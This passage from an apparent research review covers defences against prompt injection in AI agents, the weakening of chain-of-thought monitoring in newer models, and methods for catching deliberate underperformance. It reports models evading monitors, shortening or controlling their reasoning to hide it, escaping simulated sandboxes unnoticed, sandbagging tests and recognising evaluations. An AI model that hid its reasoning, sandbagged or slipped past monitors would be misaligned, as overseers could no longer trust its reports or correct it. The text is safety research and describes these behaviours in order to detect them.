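| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for two of the older models and almost none for the newest, GPT-5.5, which already resisted these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have beaten every frontier model they tried. The benchmark also cannot prove that CaMeL's barrier is perfect, because even with no successes in 949 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 0.4%. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence, because it explains why a planted instruction cannot add a step to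 the plan.

The design also makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no attackers involved, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance. If an invoice mentions a credit note, an ordinary agent can find it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner allowed for this.

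These tests ran CaMeL without any data policies, which can also block harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues turned the policies on and gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. It completed 49. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and the policies caused most or all of the remaining 26 failures. The policies may therefore have blocked about a quarter of the harmless tasks, although a better planner might have found permitted ways to do some of them.

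Nobody can yet trace which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a system has to assume that all of them did, so the output inherits every label on the input. After a few steps, almost everything may carry a warning label, which would make the labels uninformative.

The strongest models had smaller losses with this kind of barrier, which suggests that the losses may shrink as planners improve, although the pattern across the five models was not perfectly regular.

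### Extending the design in 2026

The few attacks in the table that still succeeded all got through at the boundary between agents. One agent treated some outside text as data, then included it in a request to another agent, which read the request as a trusted instruction. Each agent was protected individually, but the team as a whole lacked complete mediation. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the maintenance benchmark, it lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

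Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare in advance for whatever the screen might show. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The study reports that the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when allowed five attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks without protection, while the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

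Planted instructions could not add actions to these plans, but false information on the screen could still steer the agent towards the wrong branch. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. In the invoice example, a forged invoice that matched a real purchase order would also trigger a payment, though only to the account in the company's records.

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so an agent may do most of the work before reaching a forbidden step, and its policies cannot easily express requirements about the plan as a whole. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a mathematical model of every route it could take and checks that model before any tool runs. The company could require, for example, that approval comes before payment on every route, and that the agent eventually resolves every disputed invoice or passes it to a person. If a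 plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of how, and the planner uses it to write a new plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on a simulated security team with seven rules about approvals, the order of steps and unfinished work. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but is little evidence of how often real plans would break such rules. CaMeL still has to check facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the agent uses it.

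### Rules that people can check

People can scrutinise explicit rules in ways they cannot scrutinise a learned monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three advantages of such rules. People can explain a refusal by pointing to the rule behind it. They can check the rules and the code that enforces them against a specification, as well as test them on known attacks. They can also tighten the rules without losing earlier protection.

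The second advantage depends on keeping the code simple, as Anderson required, and CaMeL falls somewhat short of this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that even a restricted form of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of the ways one value depends on another, and so label untrusted data as trusted. Engineers can repair such a flaw once they find it, but a capable agent might find it first. The company may also be unable to put everything it cares about into rules.

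The third advantage matters most to a company that keeps revising its safeguards. If the company removes the invoice agent's permission to pay overseas accounts, every payment the old rules blocked stays blocked, as long as the enforcement code works and has not changed. But after retraining the fraud monitor to catch a new trick, the company has to test again whether the monitor still catches the old ones.

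## Will reasoning and actions keep giving models away?

The fraud monitor works only while something in the invoice agent's reasoning or payments looks wrong. One argument is that the most elaborate kinds of misbehaviour will always leave visible signs, because the agent could not carry them out without writing down its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has cast more doubt on that argument than any earlier OpenAI model.

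### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases the argument on a Transformer's need to use its written text as working memory. Applied to a fraud that runs for months, the argument has four premises:

1. The fraud takes more dependent steps than the agent can complete without writing.
2. The agent has nowhere except readable text to put its intermediate results.
3. A monitor that reads the text can understand it.
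4. What the agent has to write includes something incriminating.

If all four hold, the agent either gives itself away or fails, even if it is dishonest and careful.

The premise about incriminating content is probably the hardest to test. An agent planning a fraud could use its chain of thought to list payment dates, work out cash balances and compare suppliers, as an honest agent might. It might never write down what the figures are for, because that may take very little reasoning. A monitor might still notice that these calculations aren't needed to pay invoices, but that is much weaker evidence than a confession.

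### Counting the steps between written words

One way to check whether a model needs to write out its reasoning is to measure the longest chain of dependent operations its architecture allows between one written token and the next. The length of this chain matters because each operation depends on the result of the one before, so the model can't shorten it by running operations in parallel.

A Transformer with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layers' worth of dependent steps before it picks a token, and only that token travels from the top layer back to the bottom. If the model picks from 200,000 possible tokens, each one carries less than 18 bits of information (log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6). But by writing 1,000 tokens, the model can chain up to 100,000 layers' worth of steps. Long reasoning therefore depends on writing, which a monitor can read.

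This count is a ceiling. Trained models may use little of the depth available to them, and nobody can convert 100 layers into minutes of human work. The count also ignores how much a model can compute in parallel. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an experiment in which testers added a string of counting numbers to each question. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave Astra more positions at which to compute in parallel. With 500 of them, its score on competition maths rose from 77% to about 89%, still with no written reasoning.

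*Recurrent depth* weakens the necessity argument more directly. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. If the model above runs 40 of its 100 layers four times, it performs 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 layer steps per token instead of 100. Between loops, the intermediate result returns to the first repeated layer as activations, which are thousands of numbers that people cannot read directly. The model can therefore keep its working in activations instead of text.

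A few loops only raise the limit on how much a model can reason without writing. With enough loops, a model could do all its long reasoning inside them and write only the answer. Developers can add loops without adding layers, so a model's size no longer limits its depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that Astra is a looped Transformer and argues that such designs can further increase what a model does without writing.

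### How much Astra can do without writing

Tests can measure this ability without knowing anything about the architecture. A model's *no-CoT time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time without writing any reasoning. Testers collect tasks with known or estimated human times, stop the model from reasoning in text, and fit a curve to its success rate:

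p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

UK AISI's estimate for Astra in September was about 30 minutes, on maths problems only. Its December figure was about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. These times are roughly how long a strong competition student would need for the problems. No model that UK AISI had tested before Astra got beyond about 6 minutes. UK AISI had little testing time in September and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the estimate too high. The ten-minute gap is small compared with these uncertainties, so the two figures are best read as estimates of the same jump, to five to seven times the previous best.

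An independent estimate has an even wider range. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them. Because so few tasks were hard enough for Astra to fail, the fitted curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours with almost no upper limit. The paper therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

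One commenter objected that the real data gave no reason to expect those zeros. The testers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do a 32-hour task with no written reasoning. That seems right, but the upper end of the estimate still rests on an assumption. The lower end is firmer, because the testers still got 9 minutes when they instead dropped every benchmark that Astra had mastered, which probably biases the result downwards.

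The same method had given GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3 minutes, but with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. Scores on individual tasks are clearer evidence of a change.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of references | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
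| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's prompt was better than GPT-5.5's at eliciting answers without reasoning, which may explain some of the difference. But several of the largest gains came on tasks with many dependent steps, where a model should do poorly without reasoning if the necessity argument is right.

A single figure for Astra's horizon also leaves out a lot of variation. On the benchmarks that gave usable results, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours, with a median of two to three minutes. Success also falls off slowly as tasks get longer (s is about 0.55), so the curve that gives Astra a 50% chance on 19-minute tasks gives it an 80% chance only on tasks of a minute and a half. An agent with one chance to commit a fraud could not rely on 19 minutes of unwritten planning.

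Commenters disagree about how much harm a model could do with that much time. One argued that four minutes is plenty for a person to wonder about escaping and pick some harmless-looking first steps, and that a model can have such thoughts any number of times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors if AI companies are moderately competent, but called the trend extremely concerning. Half an hour is more than enough for the invoice agent to invent a pretext for one false payment. It is probably not enough to plan months of consistent forged orders, though the agent could plan some of that in pieces.

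The pace also surprised researchers who had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### What monitors could still see in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of Astra with the three kinds of monitor OpenAI had compared in *Monitoring Monitorability*: CoT-only, action-only, and one that is given everything, which the card calls a full-context monitor.

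In the first set of tests, nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. Both CoT-only and full-context monitors did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap closed, but it persisted in tests of destructive actions and in health questions where the patient offers an opinion. In those cases, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave did not appear to depend on that information.

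Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, but this is only partly reassuring if models' reasoning stops revealing misbehaviour. In two of the tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged more often that it had used a hint. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, however, Astra scored as more monitorable only because it hid the leak less skilfully. In two others, the difference came mainly from monitors misjudging Sol.

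Monitors given only actions also remained much weaker overall than those that could read the reasoning. The time-horizon tests showed a similar gap when Astra itself was the monitor and answered without writing out its own reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of the bad cases in one set when given both reasoning and actions, and 54% when given only actions.

#### Control over the reasoning

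Monitoring is harder when a model can choose what to write in its reasoning, as well as when it writes less. *CoT controllability* is how well a model can obey instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. OpenAI's test pairs ordinary exam problems with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so models should be compared on reasoning of similar length. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

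Only six months earlier, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* concluded that controllability was unlikely to undermine monitoring for the time being. It recommended that developers keep tracking controllability, and this tracking has proved useful sooner than the paper's findings suggested.

A model that can control how it writes its reasoning can't necessarily hide what it is planning. If it plans a fraud in lowercase, a monitor can still read the plan. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to think about anything except the question. It described a quiet room with a wooden desk and then answered correctly, but the question only asked who had a certain nickname, which Astra could recall without working anything out. The example shows that a model can break its habit of writing down its thoughts about a task, which monitors rely on. It doesn't refute the necessity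 argument, because the task didn't require written reasoning.

The necessity argument would be seriously weakened if Astra could disguise reasoning that it needed, but OpenAI tested for this and found no sign of it. When Astra had to solve an extra maths problem that required written working, a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant maths always noticed. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. This conclusion is slightly too optimistic, because the monitor knew what to look for and irrelevant algebra is easy to spot, whereas the reasoning behind a fraud could look like ordinary bookkeeping.

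#### When Astra had a reason to hide

In one test, Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor would read its chain of thought, and as a result it occasionally evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought. In its other tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. In one of these, OpenAI gave it a normal coding task and a harmful side task inside a reconstruction of the company's own systems. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting the side task past the same kind of monitor, especially with step-by-step guidance and when it reasoned little.

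Monitors that could see Astra's actions caught far more. Astra almost never evaded a full-context monitor built for this test. OpenAI had tuned that monitor to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms, which a company can't do across millions of ordinary actions. OpenAI's production system pages the security team only for alarms above a certain level of seriousness, and Astra sometimes stayed below that threshold.

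Actions help least when misconduct looks the same as an honest failure, as with sandbagging, which Astra could do undetected when told to.

### UK AISI's sandbox test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a broader decline across the models AISI tests before release. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor and colleagues add that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

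Researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The relevant figure depends on the threat. Refusals offer some protection when an outsider asks a model to break out, but none when a model tries to break out on its own initiative, so the 45% applies in that case. The version UK AISI tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The newest model in the study, identified only by the codename DERWENT, scored 32%, so the rate has not risen with every release.

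The monitor caught nearly every case in which an escape required the most complex actions. The necessity argument seems to apply to actions too, since elaborate harm requires elaborate steps, which are hard to pass off as routine work. The result also suggests that a strong barrier makes escapes easier to detect, because an agent that could leave a weak sandbox with a few unremarkable actions has to do something that stands out when there is no easy way out.

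UK AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models would do it without being told to. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the decline isn't confined to OpenAI and Anthropic.

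### The dispute over causes

Critics first blamed the architecture. The day before Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, responded to a press report about the technique behind the model by warning that the technique might make monitoring "difficult or impossible". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of the ensuing argument had co-written the 2025 position paper on monitorability. They included Pachocki, and the paper called for developers to report such losses of monitorability.

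OpenAI did report it, and gave a different explanation. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in Astra's controllability, and "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It found that controllability had risen together with the ability to work without a chain of thought. This fits a simple explanation, that a more capable model needs to write less and is better at following instructions, including those about its reasoning.

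In November, OpenAI published a study which found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is consistent with the September statement, which was about controllability, but the system card did not clear the architecture altogether. Critics are right to ask the separate question of how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's longer no-CoT horizon.

The same study found that models with lower *perplexity* do better work without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely options. draganover collects further evidence for this link and wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. If the link is causal, it is bad for monitoring, because a language model's initial training is designed to lower perplexity, and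 each better base model would then need to write less of its reasoning down. But better base models also tend to differ in size, data and design, so the correlation alone doesn't show that lower perplexity causes the improvement.

Critics doubt that capability explains everything. Astra's no-CoT horizon was far above what the forecasters expected from the earlier trend. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* also found that more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, made models worse at controlling their reasoning, whereas Astra got better at this as the training went on. A smooth rise in general ability would not obviously produce this apparent reversal. OpenAI says it is still investigating.

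Some suspect that training has put pressure on the reasoning itself. OpenAI had already disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several earlier models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Pressure can also be indirect. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for a concise or inoffensive answer could also change the reasoning.

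The pattern of Astra's results gives this suspicion some support. Even when the reasoning was of equal length, the decline persisted in tests involving destructive actions and health advice, where candid reasoning might look bad. Greater efficiency alone would give no particular reason to expect less openness in those tests. But there were only two of them, so the results are at most a hint that the suspicion is correct.

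The remaining possible cause is training data. OpenAI's November study found that both reinforcement learning and data written by other models can increase controllability. Public discussion of monitoring may also matter, since models now learn from a lot of text about how developers read chains of thought. During one test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Whether such text made Astra more guarded is still conjecture.

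Developers' options depend on why monitorability falls. If it falls only because models get better at predicting text, developers can slow the decline only by giving up capability or finding another way to see what models are doing. If their training methods or data are responsible, they may be able to undo some of the damage. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new evidence that its alignment training carries over to new situations, but it did not give a figure.

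Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer some evidence that repair is possible. They add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In mathematical terms, it increases the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is what remains afterwards. The method trains the model without a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. They had compressed the reasoning of one, trained another against a monitor, and used synthetic documents to make the third's reasoning less revealing. Monitorability improved in all three.

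However, the method restores a habit, and a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning can still do so after the training. The method also rewards reasoning that predicts what the model will do, even if it omits why. The invoice agent could write "pay Hartley Plumbing on the 28th" and do so, without mentioning that it was paying late to make the month-end accounts look better.

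## Can deliberate underperformance be caught?

A monitor may notice the steps involved in an elaborate fraud, but sandbagging only requires an agent to do a task badly. Suppose the company asks the invoice agent to look for overcharging, and the agent deliberately overlooks a few inflated invoices from one supplier. Its log would show that it read the invoices and missed something, which honest agents and people often do.

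Rules don't help much either, because they can stop an action, such as a payment the bank refuses, but not a failure to notice a problem. If the company required the agent to check every invoice, the agent could still check them badly.

Sandbagging is especially serious in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model that could help someone make a weapon scores as if it couldn't, its developer may release it with too little protection. Sandbagging outside tests also matters, particularly in safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other reversible threats.

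### A game with hidden sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people that tested whether anyone can catch a sandbagging model. The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research group.

The red team built five models: two that sandbagged and three that were honest. It made the sandbaggers by *password-locking*, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. If the score rises when the password is supplied, the model already had the ability. The rules required the password to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test.

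The red team also chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, hard science questions, cybersecurity puzzles, and noughts and crosses. It gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so that the blue team could not simply flag any model that seemed odd.

The blue team received the models and their scores, but did not know which ones sandbagged or how the red team had trained them. It could compare each model with a small one it knew was honest, but not with the other four. This is because testers in a real audit may have only one model to judge. The team had 160 person-hours to examine the models, then another 80 in which it could also train them. The table shows how confident the team was that each model sandbagged.

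| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on cybersecurity only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, no quirks | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. At the end of the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's confidence levels were probably exaggerated, because to win it had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model no more than 50%.

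The testers had little evidence to work with, and they mistook Yew's ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Yew was a copy of the small honest model they were using for comparison, padded to look larger, so they expected it to do better. An AI tool that reviewed Baobab's answers made a similar mistake. It flagged a score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half and a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

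### What the testers tried

The study covers ten methods. Black-box methods use only what a model writes and does, white-box methods look inside the model, and training-based methods change it.

| Family | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Reading transcripts for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Black-box | Changing the prompt to raise the score | Honest models often gained as much |
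| Black-box | Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, in case it gave itself away | Sandbaggers revealed no more than honest models |
| White-box | Probes trained on honest and dishonest statements | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak, misled by quirks |
| White-box | Probes trained on models told to sandbag* | About as useful as the other probes |
| White-box | Adding random noise to the model's weights* | Small, unreliable gains, with or without sandbagging |
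| White-box | Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label* | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
| Training | Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored full ability, but some honest models also gained |
| Training | Training on a correct answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training | Training the model not to refuse requests | No gains, and most scores fell |

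*The researchers tried these only after the game, when they knew which models sandbagged.

The black-box methods failed mainly because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so they made the kind of mistakes an honest weak model makes. In an easier trial game, the red team had trained one model on outputs produced under instructions to underperform. That model sometimes made obviously deliberate errors, and the blue team caught it by reading its answers. The honest models in that game had no quirks, and the blue team raised no false alarms.

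The probes did better than the blue team realised. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the team had no good way to confirm what the probes were detecting and largely disregarded them.

The team went wrong with Oak in a different way. It had rightly suspected Oak of deliberate underperformance after a change of prompt raised the model's cybersecurity score by 8 points. In the second phase, the team ran out of time to train models on the cybersecurity test, so it trained Oak on other tests. Oak's scores did not improve and the team became less suspicious, which left its judgement less accurate than if it had not trained Oak at all. A later check showed that one correct cybersecurity demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

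### How realistic the game was

Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates because they had only ten models across both games and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, and nearly all the tests had answers a computer can check. Sandbagging may be harder to spot in open-ended work such as research.

It is less clear whether password-locked models are harder or easier to catch than real sandbaggers would be. The red team built underperformance directly into the models, so the models never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own ends would have to work out which tests to fail and by how much, and a monitor might spot that reasoning in its chain of thought. In an informal commentary on the study, Taylor, Black and colleagues add that their sandbaggers probably didn't represent themselves as sandbagging,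 which would make questioning them less useful. But a real sandbagger might adapt to the testers' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

According to the commentary, a more basic problem is that a password-locked model and an honest model whose testers haven't found the best prompt both perform better under some change to their input. The blue team had to tell apart two kinds of underperformance that differ mainly in their cause. Real testers would have the same difficulty, so some of the false alarms were realistic.

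### Earlier results with probes

The probes' mixed record in the game fits what UK AISI found earlier in 2025. In a research update introduced by Bloom and Cooney, its researchers told a small model to sandbag on fairly simple questions. Deception probes detected the sandbagging consistently well, while an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning did worse as the questions got harder.

They then tested a larger model on cybersecurity puzzles, where telling it to do badly cut its success rate from 46% to 26%. The monitor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen sandbagged attempt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, was 74% (guessing would score 50%). The probes scored 97% to 99%. With an alarm threshold set on ordinary conversations, the better version of the probe caught 88% of sandbagged attempts, with a 2% false-positive rate. This result is good, but it came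 from only 17 sandbagged attempts and depended on how the researchers set the threshold.

A commenter on the update pointed out that a probe might be detecting leftover traces of the instruction to sandbag, which a model sandbagging for its own reasons would not have received. The researchers' next experiment gives this objection some support, since the probes did significantly worse on models trained to sandbag than on models told to do so.

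The update also includes a search for real cases. UK AISI had an AI monitor read 2,700 records of its own agent tests from January to March 2025. The monitor flagged 12 for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all 12 to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 84% of artificial examples, but most of those included an open description of the sabotage. The search is therefore decent evidence that models at the time weren't sandbagging openly, but it provides little evidence about subtler cases.

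### Training every model before the test

Testers don't need to know which models are sandbagging if they train every model on correct demonstrations before measuring what it can do. Because every model gets the same training, this would work even on a sandbagging model whose deliberate mistakes looked exactly like honest ones.

The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a record of a stronger model solving one problem from the test, then kept the version with the highest score. One demonstration from the right test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the researchers established this for Oak only after the game. Cedar scored higher after this training than it did with its password.

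One worked example can't teach a model much chemistry, so a big gain suggests that the ability was already there. A small gain is ambiguous, because two honest models also improved by 10 points, Baobab on the science questions and the small comparison model on some of the reasoning problems. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning game.

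These gains are false alarms for a tester trying to identify sandbaggers, but they do no harm if the aim is to measure ability. An honest model that improves after one example was more capable than its first score suggested, and the developer needs to know that too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as the short-term remedy for sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags might be deceptive in other ways. Training can remove the sandbagging without anyone learning that it happened.

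OpenAI applies similar reasoning to open refusals. When it tests a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, it also calculates a cautious score that counts every refusal as a success. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. The adjustment doesn't catch sandbagging through deliberately wrong answers, because it only changes how refusals are scored.

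### Why training can work without a diagnosis

The argument for this approach also applies outside tests. Redwood Research's *There are two fundamentally different constraints on schemers* considers a model that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. If the model does poor work, the developers can draw conclusions about it or train it to do better.

To judge whether a model is underperforming on purpose, evaluators need to know how well an honest model would have done. Redwood Research gives the example of a model whose code has one security flaw in every 3,000 lines. Nobody knows whether an honest model would write safer code, so the flaws are weak evidence of the model's aims.

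Training doesn't require that comparison. Suppose the invoice agent notices an inflated invoice but reports that everything is in order. If the company trains it on the correct answer, the training favours whatever in the model produces correct answers over whatever makes it withhold them. The company doesn't need to know why the original answer was wrong. Some of the errors it corrects will be honest mistakes, but the corrections can still make deliberate errors less likely.

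The drawback of training is that it usually needs many examples. Redwood Research guesses that a single attempted escape could easily persuade a developer that the model was dangerous, but would be very hard to train away. In the auditing game, however, training on a single demonstration worked. This may be because password-locked models are unusually easy to fix, as Taylor and colleagues warn.

### Where training fails

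Training on demonstrations requires correct ones, which may not exist for open-ended research. Even when they do, training a reasoning model on another model's work can disrupt its own way of reasoning and make it perform worse.

Developers can use reinforcement learning instead if they can judge the results reliably. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. But this can only reinforce good answers that the model actually produces. If it gives a good answer once in 100,000 attempts and training samples 1,000, the chance of seeing even one is about 1%:

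1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.01

A model could exploit this by consistently avoiding good answers during training, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform in this way can resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. A demonstration avoids the problem because it supplies the good answer.

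Without a reliable grader, developers would have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the improvement carries over to the rest. It did for Cedar, which sandbagged on most tests. Training Cedar on a science question raised its cybersecurity score by 17 points. But training Oak on other tests did not improve its score on the one test where it sandbagged. A model that held back only on research and did its best on every task developers could check would be in much the same position as Oak.

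A model might also recognise when it is in training, perform well there to avoid being changed, and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Taylor and colleagues leave open whether this strategy would work against training on demonstrations. And developers often don't let outside testers train the model at all.

### How well Astra can hide it

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how far detection can fall short in a much stronger model. Researchers instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor looking specifically for sandbagging then read the models' chains of thought on questions that the models had answered correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it.

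Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made little difference to the monitor's recall, but telling it to evade detection made a large difference. The monitor then caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagged answers.

OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, that layer caught almost no sandbagging from either model, whether or not the model was trying to hide it, even though the specialised monitor could find the evidence in Sol's reasoning. On the programming tasks, recall was under 50% when Astra wasn't told to evade detection, and 2.1% when it was.

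OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment measures what Astra can do when told to sandbag, so it isn't evidence that Astra sandbags by choice. But a developer who relies on low scores in dangerous-capability tests needs some reason to think the model was trying, and after this result, the model's chain of thought is weak evidence that it was.

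A model's ability to control its chain of thought could also distort tests of monitoring. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on impossible programming tasks, monitors caught less of its cheating. They caught about the same share of Sol's cheating regardless of what OpenAI asked. Astra's greater control over its chain of thought may explain the difference.

### When models suspect a test

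A model that performed badly everywhere would be of little use, and its developer would have good reason to retrain it. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests therefore benefits from being able to tell them apart from ordinary work. This ability, called evaluation awareness, also distorts tests of how a model behaves.

UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without acting on it, so Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on actions by having an investigator examine the model's internals with interpretability tools. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's internal recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

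cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The objection is a good one. If awareness of a test made the model more cautious in most of those transcripts, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If the model took more risks because it thought nothing was real, the audit makes it look worse.

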